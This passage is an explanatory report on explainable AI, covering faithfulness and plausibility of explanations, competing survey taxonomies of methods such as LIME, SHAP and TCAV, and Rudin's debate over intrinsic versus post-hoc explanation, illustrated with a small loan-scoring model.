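# Explainable AI taxonomies and the place of example-based and generative explanations

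## What is being explained, and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it deals with machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks, hospitals and courts use such rules to help decide who gets a loan, which patients are at risk and which defendants wait for trial in jail. The rules are often too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them, including the people who built the system. Researchers have therefore developed many explanation methods. Some score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the result. Others present examples, such as a similar past case or an altered input that would have led to a different result. In the newest methods, a language model writes reasons in ordinary prose.

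### Models and their parts

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, which are measurable properties of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debt or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The function also has adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters step by step until the outputs are as close as possible to the right answers for a collection of known cases, called the training data. The trained model is the function with the parameter values reached in training. If the output is one of a set of categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", the model is a classifier. A model's output for a particular case is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future.

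Suppose that a bank has trained a very small classifier on its past loans. The model computes a score

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2,

with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and the bank approves the loan when s is at least 0. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, s = 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the bank refuses. This applicant is the query, the input whose prediction someone wants explained. The inputs for which s is exactly 0 form the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one category to the other. With two features the boundary is a straight line, income = 20 + 2 × debt. At a debt of 10 it lies at an income of 40, well above what the applicant earns.

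Anyone who can do the arithmetic can read this model, because it has only three parameters and each has a plain meaning. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and a single one usually means nothing to a person on its own. The network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list at an intermediate layer is the network's internal representation of the input, and the space of all such lists is a latent space. Inputs that the network handles similarly tend to lie close together in this space, even if they look different as raw data.

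Some models produce data instead of sorting it. A generative model learns from its training data to make new items that resemble them, and three designs matter for explanation:

- An autoencoder consists of one network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and another that rebuilds the input from that list.
- A generative adversarial network trains a network that makes artificial images against a second one that learns to tell them from real images.
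- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so that it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new image.

### Questions and the people who ask them

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, according to the definition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to the field. "Why" covers several different requests, however. The refused applicant might want to know any of the following:

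- Why this result? Income added 3 points to the score, debt took away 2, and the fixed term took away another 2.
- Why not another result? A colleague with the same income and a debt of 4 got the loan, with a score of 0.2, so the difference between the two cases lies in the debt.
- What would change the result? An income of 40 would have been enough at the same debt. An answer of this form is a counterfactual explanation.
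- How does the model work in general? A pound of debt weighs twice as much as a pound of income, and nothing else about the applicant counts.

One short formula gives all four answers here, but an opaque model may need a different method for each. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) matched methods to questions. They drew up a list of typical questions from existing explanation techniques and earlier studies of users, then discussed it with 20 design practitioners at IBM. In their scheme, scores for individual features answer "why". An example that differs slightly from the query but gets another prediction can answer "how to be that". A similar example with the same prediction can answer "how to still be this", meaning how far the input may change before the result does. For instance, the bank would still refuse the applicant if their income rose to 39.

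People also ask about things outside the model's calculations. The fuller version of the question bank described in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) has more than 50 questions in nine categories, including the training data, the system's performance and the proper use of its output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a slide deck on the research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, likewise puts "When do you fail?" next to "Why did you do that?".

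An account of how a program reached a result may not explain why the result is sensible. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reports informal trials from 1979 in which medical students and fellows ran a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug. They asked how it calculated a figure and why a reduction was sensible. The program could translate its own code into English and so report that it had applied a reduction factor of 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high. It could not give the medical reason why high calcium calls for less of the drug, because the programmers had used that knowledge to write the code but had never put it in the program. Similarly, the loan formula shows that debt counts double, but any grounds for that lie in the past loans on which the bank trained it.

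A useful explanation depends as much on who is asking as on what they ask. A developer wants to find and repair errors, an applicant wants to contest the decision or get a better one next time, and an auditor wants to know whether the model complies with the law. Liao and Varshney add the managers who decide whether to adopt a system and the professionals who use it in their work. They also point out that one person's needs change, as when a doctor wants an overview of a risk model while learning to use it and later wants the reasons for a single patient's score. Giving everyone the complete model would not meet these needs, because people with full access to a system's workings may still not understand them. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, therefore describes two acts of interpretation. An analyst interprets evidence about the model and selects an account of it, and the recipient then interprets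 that account, perhaps differently from what the analyst meant.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be wrong about the model. If the bank told the refused applicant that frequent job changes were the problem, the applicant might well believe it, although job changes are not among the model's features. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, had already listed "fidelity" separately from "naturalness". They ruled out explanations that a programmer writes in advance, because the program may later change while the text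 stays the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility, because anyone able to judge whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to mark the important words in a text, but marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the marked content words more sensible, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the model works. Because an explanation can be useful without being faithful, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or how much an explanation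 helps a person achieve a goal, as a third quality.

A convincing explanation can be far from faithful. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. The students wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, and several simplified sets of rules to explain it. Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw a set of rules that included jail terms and missed court dates but left out race and gender. Only 41 students took part in this stage, divided among four versions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

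The misleading rules gave the same prediction as the model in 98.2% of test cases, which was possible because other features in the data correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with the model on every case in the data and still name the wrong feature. In their proof, two features always have the same value, and the model tests one while the explanation tests the other. Many papers measure this agreement of outputs and call it fidelity, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

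True information can also mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the predictions of a model for the US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, and a second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and three similar candidates. Every item was correct, but none revealed the rule, and no participant worked it out. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two. The similar candidates helped hide the discrimination because they were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, and only a fraction of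 the Black men in the data had failed. The effect on opinions about fairness was less clear, with ratings differing significantly between the groups for race but not for gender or for bias overall.

Complete faithfulness is probably too much to ask. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how far people can rely on an explanation for a given model, task or region of inputs.

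### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Researchers disagree on whether interpretability and explainability are different things. Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers hold that interpretability comes first, because a model whose workings are visible is explainable by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that an interpretable model need not yield a valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably.

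Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses "interpretable machine learning" for designing models that people can understand from the start, and "explainable machine learning" for providing explanations afterwards for models that they cannot. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead defines interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever the model does to clarify its workings. Practitioners also disagree. Seven of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) regarded the terms as interchangeable, though ten connected interpretability with understanding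 a model's internals.

This report uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. Rudin's distinction between them is important, but "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" are clearer names for it. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model built to be understandable, and a post-hoc explanation comes from analyzing a model after training.

### History

Work on explanation began with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics in the 1970s, could translate the rules it had used into English but could not justify them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a rule that linked infections in people from the San Joaquin Valley to fungi, though the program contained nothing about the cause. In the early 1980s, Swartout's XPLAIN generated the advice program from a store of medical facts and recorded each step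 so that it could produce justifications. Research on explanation slowed after the 1980s, although *Semantics and explanation* (2020) traces a line of work from around 1990 that extracted if-then rules from neural networks. The abbreviation XAI first appeared in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Research revived around 2015, as neural networks with many layers were spreading and their developers needed tools to make sense of the results. DARPA drew up its XAI programme that year and started it in 2017. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, drew further attention to the subject. Even before it took effect, scholars were arguing over whether it gives people a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

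## How surveys classify explanation methods

As interest in explanation revived, XAI research grew to hundreds of papers a year, and many surveys sorted the methods into taxonomies, or schemes of named categories. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, knew of six papers with a taxonomy from 2021 alone. These taxonomies share a few basic distinctions but use different main categories, and they sometimes classify the same method differently.

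### Four methods to classify

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) makes many copies of the query with random pieces removed, such as words from a text or patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, and each coefficient shows how much one piece raised or lowered the output. A simple model that imitates a complicated one is called a surrogate model.

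SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It takes the difference between the prediction and the model's average output over a set of reference cases, and shares it out among the features. A feature's share is the average of

v(S and the feature) − v(S),

where v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the features in the set S are available, and the average runs over every order in which the features could be added.

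A saliency map is a picture in which the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly that pixel affects the prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. A computer calculates it by working backwards through the network.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018) measures how much a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes, influences a prediction, such as "zebra". The person supplies pictures with and without stripes, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's latent space that separates them. TCAV then checks how often a small step in this direction raises the "zebra" score across many pictures of zebras.

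### The common axes

Three distinctions recur across the eleven papers that Speith reviewed: stage, scope and access. Some authors add the form of the output.

Classifying explanations by stage separates intrinsic ones from post-hoc ones. The loan formula and a small decision tree are intrinsically understandable, while LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and TCAV are post-hoc methods. In their 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide understandable models into three nested levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it in their head, as with the loan formula. With 500 features, the formula would no longer be simulatable, but it would still be decomposable if each feature and coefficient had a plain meaning. If the features were obscure combinations of measurements, the formula would only be algorithmically transparent, meaning that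 a mathematician could analyze how it behaves.

Some models fall between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* includes a separate category for self-explaining models, such as a network that produces a heatmap or a sentence of justification with each prediction. The model itself produces this extra output, but the rest of the network may be as opaque as any other.

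Scope is the set of inputs for which an explanation holds. A local explanation covers one query or its close neighbourhood, and a global one covers the model's overall behaviour. LIME gives local explanations, while a partial dependence plot is global. To draw one for debt in the bank's model, an analyst sets every applicant's debt to 0 and averages the scores, then repeats this for a debt of 1, 2 and so on. The plotted averages fall by 0.2 for each extra thousand pounds. Drawing the same line for a single applicant gives the local version, an individual conditional expectation plot. Some authors add a "cohort" scope between local and global for groups of cases.

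The same method can help explain a model both locally and globally. Zhong points out that local scores, collected over a whole dataset, can support a global analysis. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too large to grasp as a whole, but a person can still follow the path that one case takes through it.

Surveys classify methods by the access they need to the model. A model-agnostic method only needs to supply inputs and read outputs, so LIME works on any classifier that gives scores. A model-specific method, such as TCAV or gradient-based saliency maps, needs a particular kind of model or access to its internals. SHAP has versions of both kinds. Its general form is model-agnostic, but TreeSHAP calculates SHAP scores from the structure of decision trees. Some methods fall in between, such as DeepRED, which extracts rules from a network using the outputs of its layers but not its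 full architecture.

*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) divides output formats into numbers, rules, text, pictures and mixtures of these. Schwalbe and Finzel separate what an explanation contains from how it is presented. For example, a designer can present the same feature scores as a list, a heatmap or a sentence.

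### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith chose eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 as representative of the field, without a systematic search. He found four approaches to building a taxonomy.

Some authors classify methods by their functioning, or how they get information out of a model. Speith's example is a 2019 overview by Samek and Müller. Their local perturbation category contains methods that alter the input slightly and observe the effect. Methods that "leverage structure" use properties of the model such as its gradients, and meta-explanations combine the results of other explanation methods. Speith expects this classification to be most useful to developers of new methods.

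McDermid and colleagues (2021) mostly classify methods by their results, into feature importance, surrogate models and examples. This suits someone who already knows what kind of explanation their users need. However, how a method works does not determine its result, or vice versa. Perturbations can produce either feature scores or a surrogate model, and a surrogate model can come from perturbations or from the original model's structure. Speith therefore argues that an adequate classification needs to include both how a method works and what it produces.

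The conceptual approach gives each method a value on several separate dimensions, such as the common axes. Vilone and Longo take this approach and focus mainly on output format. They started with about 170 peer-reviewed papers from Google Scholar and followed the references until they found no new papers. They then sorted the methods by format and divided most formats again by access. New dimensions are easy to add to such a scheme. Sokol and Flach proposed more than 30, which describe each method thoroughly but, as Speith observes, no longer provide an overview of the field.

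Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take a mixed approach. They first separate transparent models from post-hoc explanation, then divide the latter into six kinds: text, visual, local, by example, by simplification and by feature relevance. These kinds are based on different criteria. Text and pictures are forms of output, "local" is a scope, and "simplification" means building a surrogate model. Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, and Minh and colleagues use similar lists. Speith recommends such surveys to newcomers because they cover many methods and bring the most important distinctions together, but he also has the strongest reservations about their categories.

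### Where the categories break down

A diagram that puts "local", "visual", "simplification" and "feature relevance" side by side wrongly implies that each method belongs in only one category. LIME belongs in all four, because it explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model whose coefficients are relevance scores, often displayed as a heatmap. Four papers take this mixed approach, and only Minh and colleagues state that a method can belong in several categories. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, also mistakenly restrict local and visual explanations to model-agnostic methods. A gradient saliency map is both local and visual, but it needs the network's internals.

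The table shows how five surveys label the same methods, according to Speith. A dash means that he gives no label from that survey.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | simplification | feature importance, by perturbation | surrogate | mixed |
| SHAP | feature-oriented | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | – | numeric |
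| Integrated gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by gradient | local perturbations | visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | leveraging structure | visual |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation | numeric |

Many of the differences between surveys are only verbal. "Simplification" and "surrogate model" mean the same thing, as do "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance". LIME can be classified as both a surrogate and a feature importance method, because it uses a surrogate model to compute importance scores. Speith applies the access axis only to post-hoc methods, while Schwalbe and Finzel also apply it to intrinsic explanations and count every transparent model as model-specific, but this choice only affects how the models are classified.

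The labels for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are harder to reconcile. Both methods score the features of an input to a neural network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the query. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity for the query with its activity for a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT under perturbation and integrated gradients under gradients. Samek and Müller classify integrated gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under structure.

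Both assignments are defensible, because integrated gradients and DeepLIFT each compare the query with an altered input and also use the network's structure. The surveys differ over which of these should decide the category. A reader who sees either method labelled "perturbation" could assume that it needs only inputs and outputs, as LIME does, but neither can be used without access to the network's internals.

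TCAV's classification also depends on what counts as a separate explanation, which is unsettled. Speith describes meta-explanations as working on the results of other explanation methods, not directly on the model. TCAV examines the model directly, so the label fits only if each picture's calculation counts as a separate explanation that TCAV then combines with the others. Counterfactual explanations also have conflicting labels.

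### Attempts to unify the schemes

Speith proposes starting from the conceptual approach, adding functioning and result as two more dimensions, and allowing several values on each dimension. LIME can then count as post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, with perturbation as its functioning and both a surrogate model and feature relevance as its results. This avoids having to choose one category when several apply, though someone still has to decide what counts as a perturbation.

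Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the existing schemes. They searched for surveys published from 2010 to early 2021, screening by title the first 300 Google Scholar results for each search phrase and following references to further surveys. They reviewed more than 70 surveys, described over 50 of them in detail, and collected the terms used to distinguish methods. Many of these terms were synonyms. For example, authors have called model-agnostic methods "pedagogical" or "black-box", model-specific ones "decompositional" or "white-box", and those in between "eclectic" or "gray-box".

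Schwalbe and Finzel's merged taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. It begins with the problem, meaning the model's task and how understandable the model already is. It then covers the properties of the explanation method, including its inputs and outputs, how far users can interact with it, and any mathematical constraints. The last part covers ways to measure the quality of explanations, either by calculation alone, by asking people to do simplified tasks, or by testing the whole system in real use. Schwalbe and Finzel tried the taxonomy on more than 50 methods. LIME is still a "corner case", because it both scores features and approximates the decision boundary.

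Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, object that all such taxonomies rest on their authors' preferences. They propose definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by their inputs and outputs and by how they connect. In this notation, an ordinary model is a process

X × P → Y,

which takes an input from X and parameters from P and gives a prediction in Y. An explainer has an additional output, E, for the explanation. It consists of statements in a formal language or of an interpretation that gives such statements a meaning. A model-agnostic explainer receives Y × X, the model's outputs and inputs, while a model-specific one receives Y × X × P, which includes the parameters.

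A saliency map and a LIME bar chart have the same expressive power if they score the same number of features, since anyone can convert one into the other without changing its content. Barbiero and colleagues conclude from this that a user study comparing the two tests the explanation's visualization, not its expressive power. This is a formal argument for separating content from presentation, as Schwalbe and Finzel do.

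The definitions of the axes are less successful. Post-hoc and model-specific explainers are both defined as receiving Y × X × P, so the two categories have the same inputs. LIME is post-hoc but doesn't use the parameters P, so it doesn't fit the post-hoc definition. The definition of model-agnostic access also doesn't separate methods that need to query the model from those that can work with a record of its past predictions.

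Formal definitions can also be misapplied. Barbiero and colleagues list ACE, a method that finds visual concepts by grouping image patches, as model-agnostic. Schwalbe and Finzel treat it as model-specific, and they are right by either paper's definition, because ACE groups the patches by their position in the network's latent space. Unlike the disagreement over integrated gradients, this one can be settled by checking what the method requires.

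### Recording the steps of a method

Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), published in October 2026, replaces the single label with a graph of the operations that produce an explanation. Each operation has one of five roles, and an arrow joins two operations when one uses evidence from the other. Suppose that a network has labelled a photograph "guitar" and an analyst uses LIME to find out why. The roles are as follows:

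- Data interpretation puts the input into terms that people understand. Here it divides the photograph into patches, such as the neck of the guitar and the curtain behind it.
- Model interpretation reads the mechanism of the model itself. LIME doesn't look inside the network, so this role is inactive.
- Output interpretation records what the network produces, namely the "guitar" score for the original photograph and for each altered copy.
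- Post-hoc analysis covers any further investigation. LIME makes the altered copies by blanking out random patches, and later fits the linear model to the scores.
- Aggregation selects and presents the findings, for instance by highlighting the three patches with the largest coefficients. It may not add any new claim about the network.

The order of the roles varies by method, and a role can occur more than once. LIME, for example, uses post-hoc analysis to make altered copies of the input, output interpretation to record the model's scores for them, and post-hoc analysis again to fit the surrogate. The analyst also records each claim's source, the operation behind it, the earlier claims it relies on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. If the explanation needs evidence that nobody has, the analyst marks a gap in the record.

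These notes can show weaknesses that the label "local, post-hoc, model-agnostic" does not. For example, a photograph with blank patches may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's scores for it may be unreliable. Any such error enters when the analyst records the outputs, before LIME fits anything. The notes also distinguish explanations that look identical. An if-then rule is evidence from model interpretation if the model used it to make its prediction, but from post-hoc analysis if it comes from a surrogate tree.

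It is not clear whether different people would draw the same graph for the same method. Zhong did all the coding alone, including a comparison with two other frameworks on three hand-picked methods, and did not measure agreement between coders or test the framework with users. Agreement between coders is the most important test, because the conflicting labels for integrated gradients arose when competent researchers applied similar categories to the same algorithm. Zhong also says that a complete graph shows where each claim came from, but not whether the claim is true of the model or whether its recipient will understand it.

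### Choosing a method

A taxonomy is most useful for ruling methods out. An outside auditor who can send cases to the bank's model but not see its internals cannot use TCAV or gradient saliency maps. If the bank also limits the number of cases, LIME may be impractical, because it has to send the model many altered copies of each case it explains. Schwalbe and Finzel list the number of queries as a property to check for this reason. A refused applicant needs a local explanation, while a regulator looking for discrimination across all applicants needs a global one. Speith suggests arranging such questions in a decision tree that starts with whether the system already exists or is still being designed, and linking the tree to a searchable database of methods.

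A taxonomy limits the choice of explanation methods to those it covers. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, found that most surveys concentrate on explaining predictions, with a few covering the data and fewer still the quality of the results. They propose a scheme with six components, accompanied by a set of 112 questions: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and the channel for communicating with users. Someone who wants to know whether a bank's past loans were a fair sample would find no suitable method in a taxonomy that covers only predictions.

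Methods with the same labels can also give different answers. LIME and SHAP are both local, post-hoc and model-agnostic, and both assign a number to each feature. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 35 and a debt of 5, which gives a score of 0.5. For the refused applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, SHAP assigns −0.5 to income and −1 to debt, which add up to the fall in score from 0.5 to −1. A version of LIME that fits the score directly to income and debt would recover the model's own coefficients, +0.1 for income and −0.2 for debt. Income is therefore negative in SHAP and positive in LIME. Both are correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average one, who earns more, while LIME's coefficient describes the effect of a higher income. The axes don't capture this difference, but a GFGE record would, since it has to include the reference cases that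 SHAP used.

The usual axes also don't indicate whether an explanation is faithful. Speith considers adding fidelity as another dimension, because methods with access to a model's internals generally do better than those without it. That may be a reasonable first guess, but a method's fidelity varies with the model it explains. LIME would be exact for the bank's linear formula, but could be badly wrong for a network whose output changes abruptly near the query. A taxonomy can help someone shortlist methods, but they still have to test those methods on their own model and data.

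## Intrinsic and post-hoc explanation

The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation has caused the most argument of those the surveys share. Some researchers think courts and hospitals should use only models that people can understand directly. Others defend post-hoc explanations because even imperfect ones can help people.

### Two ways to understand a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts other useful information from a trained model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws a similar distinction between how a model functions internally and how it behaves. Lipton points out that people are understandable only in the post-hoc sense. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in words or by comparing the patient with an earlier one, but these explanations may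 have little to do with what happened in the doctor's brain.

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines the distinction in terms of training. A developer gets an intrinsic explanation by restricting the training algorithm to readable models, such as linear formulas or short decision trees. A post-hoc method places no restriction on training. If the method is also model-agnostic, the developer can switch to another kind of model and keep the same kind of explanation.

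Lipton called the division useful but "not absolute", and some later authors add a category between the two. Mumuni and Mumuni's 2025 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that are readable without extra work, such as linear formulas, and uses "ante-hoc" for neural networks modified to provide explanations.

### Can a post-hoc explanation be completely faithful?

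*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known attack on post-hoc explanation. By a black box, Rudin means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations of black boxes cannot be completely faithful and interpretable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes.

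If a surrogate model matched the black box completely, it could replace the black box with a readable model. A surrogate used alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the surrogate misrepresents the black box in the other 10%, and its users can't tell which cases those are.

Matching predictions would not be enough either, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading bail rules showed. Rudin gives a real example, COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, so it accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Since race correlates with age and criminal history in the data,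 a linear model could give weight to race just because it fits the true formula badly. She would call such a model a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation.

Rudin's premise is right about surrogates but too broad for post-hoc explanation in general, because many post-hoc explanations don't try to stand in for the whole model. A short explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "An income of 40 would have been enough" leaves out nearly everything else in the bank's loan formula, but it is exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. *Methods Overview* similarly notes that counterfactuals and plots that vary one feature at a time report the model's own predictions, whereas LIME and SHAP add a layer of estimation.

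### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Many people assume that a more understandable model must be less accurate. As an example, Rudin cites a chart DARPA published in 2016 that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but is not based on data. Mumuni and Mumuni print a similar chart but add that simple models do well on simple problems.

Rudin's most direct counterexample is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

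Her other main example is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years:

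1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules make correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The longer COMPAS form also leaves more room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of the factors wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). However, the comparison is weak evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but not that a short list of rules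 can match a complicated learned model. The FICO result is more relevant to that question.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

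All of this evidence comes from structured data, that is, tables whose columns have clear meanings. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, but reports that prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with parts of training images, come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. Lipton adds that in his work on patients' medical records, linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily engineered features, which are themselves hard to understand. The gap is wider still for text, where, as Leonelli (2026) observes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. The second premise is therefore well supported for loans and bail, but not for every task.

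### What should high-stakes decisions use?

Rudin's recommendation is narrower than her title. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She also has reasons other than faithfulness. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not realize they need to consider it separately.

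Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that an explanation can help a clinician without reproducing the model's reasoning, just as scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of a black-box model. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, because they could better tell when to follow the system and when to overrule it. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input.

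Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Jesus and colleagues found cases where people made worse decisions with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues think better design can reduce these risks, for instance by making clinicians record their own judgment before they see the system's. They also ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human explanations, which are often biased too. Lipton had already cautioned that when universities attribute their admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership", the explanation can hide racial discrimination, and that a machine could repeat this pattern on a much larger scale.

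The X-ray experiment is consistent with Rudin's rule, because it compares a black box with explanations to one without them, not to an interpretable model of equal accuracy. If such a model exists, Hatherley and colleagues give little reason to prefer the black box. Otherwise, Rudin's rule allows the black box, and the remaining question is whether the explanations improve decisions in that setting.

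### The Rashomon effect

Many models can predict equally well but work differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder fit the events but contradict one another. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

Rudin uses the effect to explain why accurate interpretable models might exist in so many fields. If the data allow a large and varied set of good models, at least one of them is probably simple. She offers this as a hypothesis, and even if it holds, the simple model may be hard to find.

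The same effect makes it harder to learn about the world from a model. Suppose that every past borrower in the bank's data repaid 2% of their debt each month. The bank could then use either of these formulas, with all amounts in thousands of pounds:

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

s = 0.1 × income − 10 × monthly repayment − 2

The two formulas give identical scores for every past borrower. The refused applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, repays 0.2 a month and gets −1 from both. If the applicant spreads the debt over a longer period and halves the repayment, the second formula gives 0 and the bank approves the loan, while the first still gives −1. Both formulas are readable, but past data can't show which one gives better advice.

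The Rashomon effect therefore supports Rudin's second premise, but it is a problem for anyone who treats an explanation of a model, intrinsic or post-hoc, as an explanation of the world. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk in a linear model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Rudin regards the variety of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. This is reasonable if they have sound knowledge to guide the choice. Otherwise, the reason an applicant receives may depend on an arbitrary decision by the developer.

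### Disagreement and the limits of attribution

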